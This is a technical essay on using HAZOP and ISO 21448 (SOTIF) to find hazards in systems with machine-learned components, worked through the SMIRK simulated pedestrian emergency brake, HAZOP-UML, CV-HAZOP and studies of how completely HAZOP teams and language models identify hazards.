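# HAZOP and ISO 21448 (SOTIF) for identifying the hazards of AI systems, and their limits for learned components

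## Hazards, learned components and where the two methods come from

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured review in which a team goes through a design part by part and asks how each part could deviate from its intended behavior. Chemical engineers devised it in the 1960s for process plants. ISO 21448, the international road-vehicle standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers harm a vehicle can cause even when everything in it works as built. The car industry developed it half a century later for driver assistance and automated driving. Safety engineers now apply both methods to systems with machine-learned components. These components make some mistakes even when nothing has broken, and make more of them in some conditions than in others, which makes both methods harder to apply.

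### Harm, hazard, risk and fault

In road-vehicle safety, harm means physical injury or damage to people's health. The definition comes from ISO 26262, the older standard on failures of vehicle electronics, and *ISO 26262 용어*, a Korean glossary of its terms, repeats it. A hazard is a potential source of harm. In ISO 21448, ISO (2022) narrows this to a source of harm that arises from hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. Sudden hard braking on a motorway is therefore a hazard, but a weak camera is not. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Both standards aim at the absence of unreasonable risk, so some risk always remains. Risk is unreasonable if society would judge it unacceptable in the given context by its moral concepts.

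Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, the glossary of a safety-analysis tool, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a part or a system to fail. Suppose a solder joint cracks in the camera of an automatic emergency brake. The picture freezes, and the car does not brake for a pedestrian who has since stepped into the road. The cracked joint is a fault, and a workshop could find and replace the broken part.

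A functional insufficiency can do just as much damage as a fault, even though nothing is broken. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes hard. The camera, processor and wiring all work, but the system has a limited ability to tell signs from cars, so an identical replacement would brake for the same sign. ISO distinguishes two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the designers wrote down. For example, the system cannot properly process an uncommon road sign that is missing from the specification. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor with too short a range. Either kind stays dormant until a triggering condition activates it. In the braking example, the triggering condition is whatever feature of the sign or the light led to the misreading.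 Harm also requires further circumstances, such as a car close behind whose driver cannot stop in time.

The line between a functional insufficiency and a fault is partly a convention. ISO grants that a functional insufficiency could be read as a systematic fault, meaning a mistake in the design itself, but keeps the two apart because the remedies differ. Other industries use "fault" more broadly. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car firms, applies the word to any presumed cause of a change in a system's state that may lead to failure, which could include a misread sign. ISO 21448 uses only the narrower automotive sense.

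### HAZOP: from a phenol plant to IEC 61882

Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, traces the method to 1964, when engineers in the Heavy Organic Chemicals Division of ICI, then a large British chemical company, applied method study to the design of a new phenol plant. Method study is a technique for questioning each step of a piece of work. ICI had reason to want something better than ordinary design review, because it was scaling up its plants quickly and some of them went badly. A para-xylene plant took about three years to reach full capacity, and ICI abandoned a vinyl acetate plant within six months of its first start-up. In 1968 Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell led a trial of the fully developed method on the boiler plant of an olefines unit. According to Crawley, the core of the method was already the same as it is today. The team takes a "word picture" of what a step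 should achieve and challenges it with guide words, which are short prompts such as "no" or "more".

HAZOP was first openly published in 1974, in a paper by Lawley of ICI. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *HAZOP* lists three later application guides, from 1976, 1977 and 1981, followed by the first international standard, IEC 61882, in 2001. The second edition, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), aligned its terms with ISO's risk management vocabulary and improved a worked example of a HAZOP on a written procedure. The Swedish standards institute still lists the IEC's second edition as valid.

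ICI's engineers developed HAZOP for large continuous plants in steady state. Later attempts to extend it to other kinds of system had mixed results, which are relevant to anyone applying it to machine learning. Oil companies successfully took HAZOP offshore in the late 1970s and to drilling in the early 1980s, and in 2008 the British chemical engineers' guide to the method gained a chapter on computer-controlled processes. HAZOP worked less well for batch processes. Each step of a batch is a separate action and needs its own guide words and parameters, but teams tended to treat the whole batch like a continuous flow, and Crawley reports that they missed many possible outcomes as a result.

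### From ISO 26262 to ISO 21448

Car makers already had a safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, when driver assistance spread. First published in 2011, it adapts IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, to road vehicles. It covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, which can result from random hardware failures, such as a cracked solder joint, or systematic failures, such as a programming mistake. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2011) excluded nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when it has no fault, and ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the second edition, still covered only malfunctions.

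The approach assumes that the intended function is safe and that danger comes only from departures from it, an assumption ISO 21448 states explicitly. This is reasonable for airbags or stability control, where long experience has produced trusted ways of testing. It is much less reasonable for a function that has to interpret its surroundings. An emergency braking system can be free of every fault covered by ISO 26262 and still miss a pedestrian, because its intended function was never good enough at detecting pedestrians in the lighting conditions at the time.

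A first document to fill this gap, ISO/PAS 21448, came out in January 2019 as a 54-page "publicly available specification". ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) concentrated on emergency braking and on levels 1 and 2 of the six-step scale of driving automation, at which a human driver still watches the road. Engineers could consider it for higher levels, but might need additional measures. The full standard, at 181 pages, replaced it in June 2022. It covers levels 1 to 5, clarifies the model of how hazards arise and adds a clause on the period after customers start using the function. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep behind a hands-free assistant, but excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, cyberattacks and deliberate abuse.

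The introduction to the 2019 version of ISO 21448 already mentions functions that use machine learning. In the 2022 edition, a table that divides the causes of hazardous events among standards assigns the functional insufficiencies of "artificial intelligence-based algorithms" to ISO 21448. A learned pedestrian detector therefore falls within the scope of SOTIF. A separate specification on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, was published later.

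The 2022 edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* remains in force, but it has had the status "to be revised" since 14 October 2025. ISO has registered a project for a second edition that will replace it. The project reached the working-draft study stage on 3 July 2026, well before the draft that national standards bodies vote on. The scope in the project's entry is still identical to the 2022 text, which may only mean that nobody has rewritten it yet.

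### What a learned component is

A programmer who writes conventional software states what it should do in each case. To build a learned component, developers instead collect examples, choose a type of mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, and use an optimisation procedure to set the parameters so that the function fits the examples. In supervised learning, the most common form, each example pairs an input with the right answer, such as a camera image with a box drawn around the pedestrian in it. Delseny and colleagues write the data as pairs (xᵢ, uᵢ) and the learned function as h_θ, where θ stands for the parameters. This function should come as close as possible to an unknown target function. The component's behaviour depends essentially on data rather than written instructions, so there is no line of code containing the rule for recognising a pedestrian that a developer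 could inspect or correct.

A learned function never fits its target perfectly, and Delseny and colleagues give three reasons. Approximation error arises when the chosen type of function cannot represent the target exactly. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample of all possible inputs, so the function that fits them best may not be the best fit for the rest. Optimisation error arises when the optimisation stops at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall. Estimation error is the most troublesome for a safety analysis because it concerns inputs that the developers have not seen.

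Two properties follow. The first is that the errors of a learned component are known as rates over a population of inputs. A finished detector will usually give the same answer each time it receives the same image, but nobody can work out from its parameters which future images it will get wrong. Developers can instead run it on a large set of labelled images and count its errors. A result such as "it misses 3% of pedestrians" holds for images drawn in the same way as those in the test.

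Rates are not new to safety engineering. Engineers rate electronic parts in failures per billion hours, and the Ansys tool, for one, treats that rate as constant. The second property is what makes the analogy misleading: the error rate of a learned component changes with context. Write P(c) for the share of pedestrians that the car meets in context c, for instance in daylight or at dusk, and R(c) for the share that the detector misses there. The overall rate is then the weighted sum

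R = Σ P(c) · R(c), taken over all contexts c.

In an invented example, a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in daylight and 20% at dusk. If 5% of encounters happen at dusk, the overall miss rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%. In a northern winter, with 40% of encounters at dusk, it is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%. The rate rises only because the mixture of inputs has changed; the detector is the same and nothing in it has failed. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the data used in training or testing and the data met in use. The overall rate also hides the fact that the detector misses 20% of pedestrians at dusk in either season, and it covers only the contexts that somebody thought to list.

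### The running example: SMIRK

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe an automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians whose code, training data and safety documents are all public. A Swedish group of researchers and engineers built it as a demonstrator. It runs only in a commercial driving simulator, on a simulated Audi A4, and its makers stress that nobody should ever put it into a real vehicle. It counts as level 1 driving automation because it can only brake, and the driver does everything else.

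The car has a radar and a single forward-facing camera with a fairly coarse picture of 752 by 480 pixels. A decision to brake takes these steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and a piece of conventional code works out the time to collision on the assumption that car and object keep their present motion. If the result is under four seconds, the code alerts the perception software.
2. The perception software sends the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector, a neural network of the widely used YOLOv5 family, which returns a verdict on whether the image shows a pedestrian.
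3. If it does, the image goes on to a "safety cage", a set of checks against false alarms. A second learned model, the anomaly detector, judges whether the image resembles the training data at all.
4. A rule engine applies hand-written sanity checks, for example that pedestrians do not fly.
5. An uncertainty manager puts the verdicts together. If its confidence exceeds a threshold, the brake manager brakes, in the first release always with full force.

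Two parts of SMIRK are therefore learned, the pedestrian detector and the anomaly detector, and people wrote the rest as ordinary code.

SMIRK's operational design domain, the set of conditions for which its makers specified it, is very narrow. SMIRK drives at up to 70 km/h on single-lane asphalt roads with clear markings, through open green fields and with no other traffic. It operates in the daytime, in clear weather, with the sun overhead. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Borg and colleagues chose these ideal conditions so that they could finish a complete safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough. The conditions make SMIRK easier to analyse by any method, so a difficulty that appears even here is unlikely to disappear in city traffic.

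SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "only if" forbids braking for "ghosts", such as an animal or a traffic cone that the detector takes for a person. For the learned part, the makers turned this into numerical limits, which apply once the time to collision is below four seconds:

| What the limit concerns | Limit | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in identifying pedestrians | 93% | within 80 m |
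| Missed pedestrians | at most 7% | within 50 m |
| False detections per image | at most 0.1% | within 80 m |
| Runs of five consecutive images in which the detector misses a pedestrian more than once | at most 1% of runs | within 80 m |
| Error in the pedestrian's position | at most 50 cm | within 80 m |

At 70 km/h a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, which is close to the 80-metre range. The limit on runs of images exists because a single miss rarely matters when ten images arrive each second, but several misses in a row do. Successive images of one pedestrian on one road are nearly alike, so the misses are not independent. The probability of five in a row therefore can't be calculated from a 7% miss rate as 0.07⁵, or about two in a million.

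Other requirements are not quantified. The detector must find upright pedestrians whatever their pose, size or appearance, but it need not detect people who sit or lie on the road. This is demanding because the detector learned from only three human figures, all adults: a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual. The makers generated 4,928 simulated scenarios with eight figures, 616 for each, varied speed, direction and distance, and split the data by figure into development and verification sets. The only child appears solely in the verification data, which the makers reserved for a final, independent test. Whether SMIRK brakes for a child therefore depends on how well what the detector learned from three adults generalizes to a smaller body, and a miss rate averaged over all the figures would not show this.

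## Running a HAZOP on a system with a learned component

A HAZOP team follows the same steps for any system. It fixes the scope, picks a representation of the design, divides it into nodes and states the design intent of each node, which is what the node should do. It then combines guide words with the node's attributes to produce deviations, and records causes, consequences, safeguards and actions for each deviation that makes sense. A team can apply all of these steps to SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake. The learned detector makes little difference to some of them, but it makes stating the design intent and finding causes much harder.

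### Scope, timing and team

The scope defines where the system ends and which harms count. A team could study only SMIRK's perception software, which keeps the meetings short, but they could then trace consequences only as far as a message, such as "no pedestrian reported". Studying the whole car with its driver would let them trace each deviation through to a collision, but would give them many more combinations to consider. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, warns that results become questionable when the boundary is too wide or poorly defined. A reasonable compromise is to place the nodes inside the software and trace the consequences out to the road.

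The team also has to decide how strictly to stay within the operational design domain. SMIRK's domain contains no other traffic, so a needless emergency stop there can hurt only the people in the car. A team that considers only this domain will not record a rear-end collision, the most obvious harm from a false alarm on a real road.

Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, advise holding the HAZOP as early as possible, while it can still influence the design, but the team needs a fairly complete design to examine. For process plants, NSW Planning's *Hazardous Industry Planning Advisory Paper No 8 HAZOP Guidelines* put the study in final design, before construction begins, because owners otherwise discover at commissioning that they need extra safety systems. "Final design" is ambiguous for a learned component, because the architecture exists before training but the behaviour exists only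 afterwards. A study before training can still change which data the developers collect, while a study after training can use measured error rates. A project that can run only one study should probably hold it before training, since testing will produce the error rates anyway.

HAZOP teams need people from several disciplines, and their time is expensive. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP: Our Primary Guide in the Land of Process Risks*, recommend half-day sessions because people tire and the afternoon yields much less. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, holds the team leader mainly responsible for the quality of the review, but adds that organisational failings can also spoil a study. For SMIRK, the team would want people who know the brakes, how drivers react, and the training data. Without someone who knows the training data, the team might never learn that the detector was trained on three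 adult figures and no children.

A HAZOP takes less of the experts' time if one analyst does most of the work and the experts check it afterwards. Guiochet's group worked this way on robots. But the analyst sees mainly what the drawings contain. Pasman and Rogers recall that Trevor Kletz, one of the ICI engineers present when HAZOP began, warned that automated studies could miss a serious hazard if it depends on a condition that no diagram shows but somebody in the room happens to know. An analyst working alone could miss such a hazard too.

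### Nodes, attributes and guide words

A HAZOP of a chemical plant uses a standard drawing, the piping and instrumentation diagram. A HAZOP of software can use a block diagram or a sequence diagram. A block diagram shows where each message goes, so it suits a study of interfaces. A sequence diagram lists the messages between system and user in time order, so it suits a study of timing and human behaviour. The block diagram is the better starting point for SMIRK because SMIRK is a chain of components that pass decisions to one another.

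If nodes are large, a team may overlook a deviation inside them, and if they are very small, the number of combinations becomes very large. Some causes affect several nodes at once, whatever their size, so Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, recommends adding "global nodes" for events such as floods or power cuts. In SMIRK, a dirty lens degrades the image for both the pedestrian detector and the anomaly detector that should catch its mistakes. A team that examined the two detectors separately could overlook this and count the anomaly detector as a safeguard for the pedestrian detector.

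The node for the worksheet below is the flow of pedestrian detections from the detector, through the safety cage, to the brake manager. Its design intent might be that, once the time to collision falls below four seconds, the flow carries a detection of each pedestrian within 80 metres for every image. Each detection would include a confidence value and a position correct to within 50 centimetres. If no pedestrian is there, the flow would carry no detection. The attributes are therefore whether a detection exists, the number of detections, the pedestrian's position, the confidence value, and when the message arrives.

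IEC 61882 supplies the guide words. In Guiochet's adaptation there are eleven:

- "No" negates the intent altogether.
- "More" and "less" change a quantity.
- "As well as" adds something to the intent, and "part of" leaves some of it out.
- "Reverse" gives its logical opposite, and "other than" replaces it with something quite different.
- "Early" and "late" refer to clock time, "before" and "after" to sequence.

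Applying eleven guide words to five attributes gives 55 combinations for one flow, many of them empty or repetitive. For a yes-or-no verdict, "reverse" adds nothing to "no" and "other than". The team also has to agree on what each combination means, since "more pedestrian detection" could mean more detections, higher confidence or a greater distance. Guiochet accepts that analysts will interpret a guide word differently, but doesn't think this matters much, because the aim is to find the hazard, whichever guide word leads to it. That is reasonable as long as the team considers each interpretation under some guide word.

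### A worksheet for the emergency brake

The following worksheet is an illustration based on SMIRK's published design, not the record of a real study. It applies seven guide words to "pedestrian detection", with "other than" interpreted in two ways.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible causes | Consequence on the road | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No detection arrives while a pedestrian is in the car's path | Frozen camera; lost message; misclassification | The car does not brake and hits the pedestrian at up to 70 km/h | Driver | Warn the driver if the radar tracks an object on a collision course and the detector finds no pedestrian |
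| More | Confidence is too high, so a shadow passes the threshold | Threshold set too low; misclassification | The car brakes with full force on a clear road, and a car behind may hit it | Anomaly detector; rule engine | Compare confidence values with the share of correct verdicts |
| Less | Detections arrive for only some of the images that show the pedestrian | Dropped images; misclassification | Braking starts late or breaks off, and the car hits the pedestrian at reduced speed | Driver | Specify what the brake manager does when detections stop for a few images |
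| As well as | A non-existent pedestrian in the lane accompanies a real one on the verge | Reflection; misclassification | The car brakes with full force for nothing | Anomaly detector; rule engine | Specify the response to two detections, since the domain allows one pedestrian |
| Other than | A traffic cone arrives as a pedestrian | Misclassification | The car brakes with full force for a cone | Anomaly detector; rule engine | Add cones and animals to the test images |
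| Other than | A pedestrian in the lane arrives with a position on the verge | Camera out of alignment; error in the detector's box | The car may not brake, and hits the pedestrian | Driver | Compare the camera's position with the radar's |
| Early | A detection arrives before a collision is imminent | Radar code underestimates the time to collision | The car stops hard for a pedestrian who would have crossed in time | Driver can override, if the design allows it | Test the radar code with crossing pedestrians |
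| Late | A detection arrives after the last moment for a full stop | Overloaded processor; misclassification of earlier images | The car hits the pedestrian at reduced speed | Driver | Set a time limit from radar alert to brake command |

The team can calculate some consequences, such as the impact speed for the "late" row. At an assumed deceleration of 8 m/s², a plausible value for hard braking on dry asphalt, a car travelling at 70 km/h (19.4 m/s) needs v²/2a = 23.6 metres to stop. If braking starts t seconds after the last moment at which the car could stop in time, the car reaches the pedestrian at a speed of √(2avt). A delay of three images, or 0.3 seconds, gives an impact at about 35 km/h, and a delay of five images gives about 45 km/h.

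By the same arithmetic, the four-second window opens 78 metres away, which leaves 54 metres, or about 2.8 seconds, before the car has to brake. If a pedestrian stands in the lane throughout, the detector can miss them in the first twenty images and still prevent the collision, but a few misses may injure someone who steps into the lane when the car is 24 metres away. SMIRK's limit on misses in runs of five images is the same anywhere within 80 metres, whereas the calculation supports a stricter limit close to the car.

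### What the worksheet finds and where it stalls

The worksheet also shows an imbalance in SMIRK's safeguards. An image reaches the safety cage only after the detector has found a pedestrian in it, so the anomaly detector and the rule engine protect against needless braking. In the "no" row, the driver is the only safeguard. This may be a sensible choice for a system in which the driver stays responsible, but the team should make it knowingly. The team can find this imbalance without knowing anything about neural networks. The messages at the interface have a stated meaning, and the consequence on the road depends only on the message and the traffic, whether a network or hand-written code produced the message.

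Suppose the team now makes the detector itself a node. The network passes the image through many layers, each of which turns one large array of numbers into another. "More" applied to one of these numbers would mean a value higher than intended, but nobody intended any particular value. Training fitted only the final output to the labelled examples and set no targets for the numbers in between, so they have no design intent to deviate from. The team should still ask what happens if a memory fault corrupts one of the numbers, but that question doesn't cover cases where a network with no fault misses a pedestrian.

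Even at the output, the design intent is ambiguous. SMIRK's requirements allow the detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. If the intent is "detect every pedestrian", the "no" deviation will occur routinely in a system that meets its specification. If the intent is "miss at most 7%", a deviation can only be a miss rate measured over many images, not a single miss. The first reading suits a worksheet better because a single miss can lead to a collision. But the team then has to accept that some deviations are certain to happen, and a HAZOP offers no way to work out what rate is acceptable. Guiochet notes that even for ordinary robots, the likelihood of a deviation is usually too complex or impossible to obtain.

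"Other than" is too broad to guide the search for errors in a classifier's output, because it means "wrong output" and covers every error the classifier can make. On a pipe, a guide word narrows the search. "Reverse flow", for example, prompts an engineer to look for a place where the downstream pressure could exceed the upstream pressure. The "no" row for a detector is also broad, since it includes both a missed child and a missed man in a dark suit, although the remedies may have little in common. The team can split the row by age, clothing or light, but it has to think of these distinctions itself.

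Six of the eight rows list "misclassification" as a cause, but it does not explain the deviation in any of them. In a plant, "no flow" may be caused by a stopped pump, and an engineer can inspect the pump, fit an alarm to it or install a second one. "No detection because of misclassification" describes the same event twice, and the only action it leads to is improving the detector, which the developers were already doing. The frozen camera and the lost message in the same row each have an obvious check.

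The causes recorded for ordinary software can be hardly more informative. Both rows of Guiochet's sample worksheet list "HW/SW failure" and "specification error". But in hand-written code an engineer can trace the deviation to a particular line and correct it, which is impossible in a learned detector.

A more useful entry for SMIRK would be "the training data contain no children", which the team can check and act on. It is still a hypothesis about what the detector will miss, since the detector may find children well and miss some adults for a reason nobody has considered. The entry also comes from someone who knows the data, not from any of the eleven guide words, which is why some researchers have written guide words for images and training data.

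### HAZOP-UML: an adaptation for robots

Guiochet's HAZOP-UML is a well-documented example of adapting HAZOP to a new kind of system. He and his colleagues at LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, France, developed it for robots that work close to people. They thought the choice of attributes was the weak point of an ordinary HAZOP because the whole study depends on it and there is no systematic way to choose them. They therefore took the attributes from diagrams that software engineers normally draw in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation.

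The method uses three kinds of diagram. A use case describes a task and the conditions that must hold before, during and after it. A sequence diagram shows the messages between robot and user, which may be physical contacts. A state machine shows the robot's operating modes. For each kind of diagram, Guiochet wrote a table that defines every guide word in advance. For instance, "other than" applied to a condition means that the robot treats the condition as true when it is false, or the reverse.

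One project used a motorised walker that helps frail people stand up. One condition for the standing-up task is that the battery has enough charge to finish the movement and help the patient sit down again. Applying the guide word "No" to this condition gives a deviation in which the robot starts even though the charge is too low. It then stops halfway, and the patient loses balance or falls. The analyst recommended working out the worst-case power consumption beforehand and using the lower bound of the estimated charge.

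The other two projects concerned mobile robots with an arm, meant to share factory floors with workers. The table adds up Guiochet's counts for use cases and sequence diagrams:

| | PHRIENDS (factory robot) | MIRAS (walker) | SAPHARI (factory robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use cases / sequence diagrams | 9 / 9 | 11 / 12 | 15 / 16 |
| Deviations the analyst considered | 1,694 | 993 | 2,520 |
| Deviations with a meaningful interpretation | 768 | 297 | 152 |
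| Interpreted deviations with a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
| Hazards | 21 | 16 | 28 |

Each study took less than half a month of one person's work, so the number of combinations was manageable. The share of deviations that the analyst found meaningful fell from 45% in PHRIENDS to 6% in SAPHARI. Each project had a different robot and a different analyst, so the fall could be due to either or both. SAPHARI had the fewest interpreted deviations but the most hazards, which suggests that the number of completed rows is not a reliable measure of thoroughness.

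For the walker, Guiochet compared the result with an earlier preliminary hazard analysis, a workshop in which a safety analyst and robot experts had looked for hazards without applying guide words to diagrams. By his count, the workshop had recorded six of the 16 hazards that HAZOP-UML found. The ten it missed included the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. An additional study of the state machine, covering 215 deviations, found no new hazards. The comparison favours HAZOP-UML, but the laboratory that invented the method also ran the comparison, and nobody knows how many hazards both analyses missed.

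Some guide words produced far more meaningful deviations than others. In PHRIENDS, the analyst found a meaning for all 95 "other than" deviations of use-case conditions, but for only three of the 39 "late" ones. The vaguest guide word was the most productive. This suits HAZOP-UML, which deliberately aims only to list hazards, but it helps less in finding out why they arise.

Guiochet notes that neither the UML diagrams nor the worksheets record environmental conditions, although the same scenario may have different deviations and consequences in bright or poor light. This is the most relevant limit for a learned component. A HAZOP-UML study of SMIRK would include the row "the system judges that no pedestrian is present when one is" and correctly trace it to a collision, but the worksheet would have no column for lighting conditions such as dusk.

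### How completely HAZOP teams find hazards

Some problems with running a HAZOP on a learned component arise in any HAZOP. Ladkin (2005), in *Ontological Analysis*, argues that HAZOP cannot answer the question "Have you thought of everything?" Contessotto (2024), in *Towards phenomena-based HAZOP support*, lists reasons why teams miss accidents: the accident was outside the scope, its mechanism was unknown, or the team judged it not credible or overlooked it.

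Few studies have measured how well HAZOP identifies hazards, and most are old. For his 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas had analysts carry out independent HAZOPs of the same object and compared the results with each other, with other methods and with accident records. Caseley, Guerra and Froome report his figures in *Measuring Hazard Identification* (2006). HAZOP found 89% of the hazards within its intended range and 71% of those that appeared in accident reports. Independent analysts agreed fully on the hazards in only one of three experiments, and agreement fell as low as 50% when Suokas also counted the deviations and standing conditions behind the hazards. He attributed many omissions to the search method itself, which is closer to rules of thumb than to an algorithm.

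Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank, and judged which contributing factors HAZOP and three other methods would have identified. They judged that the methods would have identified 55% of the factors overall. The share was 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions and 33% for management and information. These are after-the-fact judgements about four methods together, so they are weak evidence of how HAZOP performs alone. But one of the factors they found hardest to identify was a plant operator's wrong diagnosis of the state of the process, which is similar to a detector's wrong reading of the road.

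Caseley and colleagues had a rarer opportunity. Two contractors were competing for the same British defence project, a piece of equipment for a land vehicle, and each compiled its own list of hazards from the same requirements using HAZOP, checklists and past experience. The researchers estimated the total number of hazards in the way biologists estimate animal populations. If the teams find N₁ and N₂ hazards and have N₁₂ in common, the estimated total is

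N = N₁ · N₂ / N₁₂.

Halfway through the assessment phase, excluding some features that the customer later dropped, the contractors' lists held 45 and 33 hazards, with 22 in common. This gives an estimated total of 67.5 hazards, of which the contractors had found 67% and 49%. At the end, the lists held 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common, giving an estimated total of 47, of which they had found 85% and 88%. Some of the missed hazards were surprisingly obvious. One team had missed excessive vibration, and the other had missed inadequate ventilation. The contractors also rated severity differently for 12 of the 35 shared hazards. In two cases, one chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic", though differences between the designs accounted for some of the disagreement over severity.

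The final figures are probably too favourable. The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Hazards that are hard for everyone to find stay off both lists, so the estimate omits them. A different auditor also matched the lists the second time, which may account for part of the improvement. Still, it would be normal for a HAZOP by competent people to miss one hazard in seven, and a HAZOP of SMIRK should be judged by that standard. Repeating a HAZOP may help. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) found that teams at Indonesian oil and gas facilities identified safeguards better when they revalidated earlier studies.

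### Language models as HAZOP analysts

Engineers have tried to automate HAZOP since the late 1980s, at first with hand-written rules and now with language models. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same piping and instrumentation diagram and the same prompt, and compared the resulting worksheets with one by experts. All four scored above 86% on similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid, so a worksheet can evidently resemble a good one and still be largely wrong. The safeguards they proposed were mostly procedures. These models are no longer current, but Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, tested nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, on a related task, the analysis of driving situations in which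 a fault makes a car accelerate unintentionally. They used 1,000 test cases set aside from 3,000 collected from industry. The models usually identified the people at risk but were poor at rating the risk. When asked to reason step by step, they wrongly rated 41% of safety-relevant cases as needing no special safety measures, up from 15%. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, warns that people who review such drafts may spend their time checking what the model wrote and stop looking for what it left out. His argument is theoretical, but the remedy takes little effort. The team does its own analysis first and only then asks the model for gaps.

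## Guide words for images, training data and model development

The most common cause in the SMIRK worksheet, "misclassification", gives the team nothing to check. More useful causes may lie in the scene and the camera, which can make an image hard to interpret, or in how the developers built the detector. CV-HAZOP (2015) mainly covers the scene and the camera, while HILLS (2022) covers a network's development and internal structure. Both keep the HAZOP procedure but apply guide words to new kinds of node and add some new guide words.

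### CV-HAZOP: vision as a flow of information

In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues at the Austrian Institute of Technology set out to determine which images a test set for computer vision must contain. Nobody can test every image, because the number of possible greyscale images of 640 by 480 pixels has about 740,000 digits. Engineers usually sort inputs into classes and test one example of each, but nobody has a mathematical definition of, say, all images that show a tree. The group therefore set out to list the situations that make vision difficult. They chose HAZOP over failure mode and effects analysis and fault tree analysis because analysts can start with little knowledge of the system and the guide words give them ideas.

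They call each such situation a "visual hazard". A glare spot on a wet road, for example, does not injure anyone by itself, and in the terms of ISO 21448 it would be a possible triggering condition rather than a hazard.

The numbers inside a network have no design intent, but Zendel and colleagues avoid this problem by following information instead. In their model, the scene contains all the information the algorithm needs, and every later step can lose or distort some of it. Anything that causes such a loss counts as a visual hazard, and the analyst records it at the place where the loss first occurs. The model has seven of these places, called locations:

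| Location | What it covers | Some of its parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Light sources | Sun, lamps, headlights | Number, position, intensity |
| Medium | Air or water between scene and camera | Transparency, particles |
| Object | A single thing in the scene | Size, texture, reflectance |
| Objects | Effects that several things have on each other | Positions, reflectance |
| Observer, optomechanics | Lens and camera body | Aperture |
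| Observer, electronics | Sensor and conversion to digital data | Exposure, sampling |
| Algorithm | The software that interprets the image | Calibration, models, history |

The locations have 52 parameters in total. The group used 17 guide words: the seven standard ones, five for space, such as "where else" and "close/remote", and five for time, such as "faster/slower", which gives 884 combinations. At least three authors covered each location, and the contributors compared their results afterwards. The work took a year and produced 947 entries, more than the number of combinations because one combination can have several meanings. Guiochet's robot studies took far less time, but each applied to one robot, whereas anyone working on computer vision can reuse this list.

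Two entries show how an analyst gets from a guide word to a visual hazard. "No", applied to the texture of an object, means that its surface looks uniform, so an algorithm that compares two pictures cannot match points on the object between them. "Close", applied to reflectance, means that a reflecting object is nearer to the camera than expected. Its reflections are then larger than expected, and the algorithm may treat the mirrored scene as real. In a city, an emergency braking system might react to a pedestrian's reflection in a shop window. A tester can photograph or simulate both situations.

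### The test with six stereo algorithms

Zendel and colleagues tested whether these entries describe real difficulties by applying them to stereo vision, which estimates distance by finding the same point in the pictures of two cameras. Six experts reviewed the 947 entries. They judged 552 not applicable to the task, could not decide on 106 from the available images, and kept 289. They then searched three public image collections for examples of the 289, marked the affected areas and ran six stereo algorithms.

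The table gives the results. The error ratio is an algorithm's share of wrong pixels in the marked areas divided by its share in whole images. A pixel counts as wrong if the algorithm's match is off by more than two pixels.

| | Middlebury 2006 (indoors) | Middlebury 2014 (indoors) | KITTI (roads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image pairs | 26 | 23 | 194 |
| Pairs with a marked visual hazard | 19 | 17 | 62 |
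| Different visual hazards found | 34 | 57 | 76 |
| Marked pixels with a known true distance | 92.5% | 91.2% | 37.4% |
| Lowest and highest error ratio of the six algorithms | 1.15–1.95 | 1.47–1.97 | 1.05–2.23 |

All 18 ratios are above 1, so every algorithm did worse in the marked areas of every collection. The group also evaluated boxes of the same size at random positions. Error rates in these boxes were close to those for whole images, so the small size of the marked areas does not explain the difference.

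All six algorithms used matching rules that people had designed by hand, not learned ones, so the test does not provide direct evidence about neural networks. It is also weakest for KITTI, its only dataset of road scenes. A laser scanner measured the true distances in KITTI, and reflections, transparent surfaces and very dark materials disturb lasers as well as cameras. As a result, the true distances are often missing where the visual hazards are.

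The test also had no control group of experts working without the checklist. They might have marked much the same areas unaided, so the result supports the content of the list more than the method that produced it.

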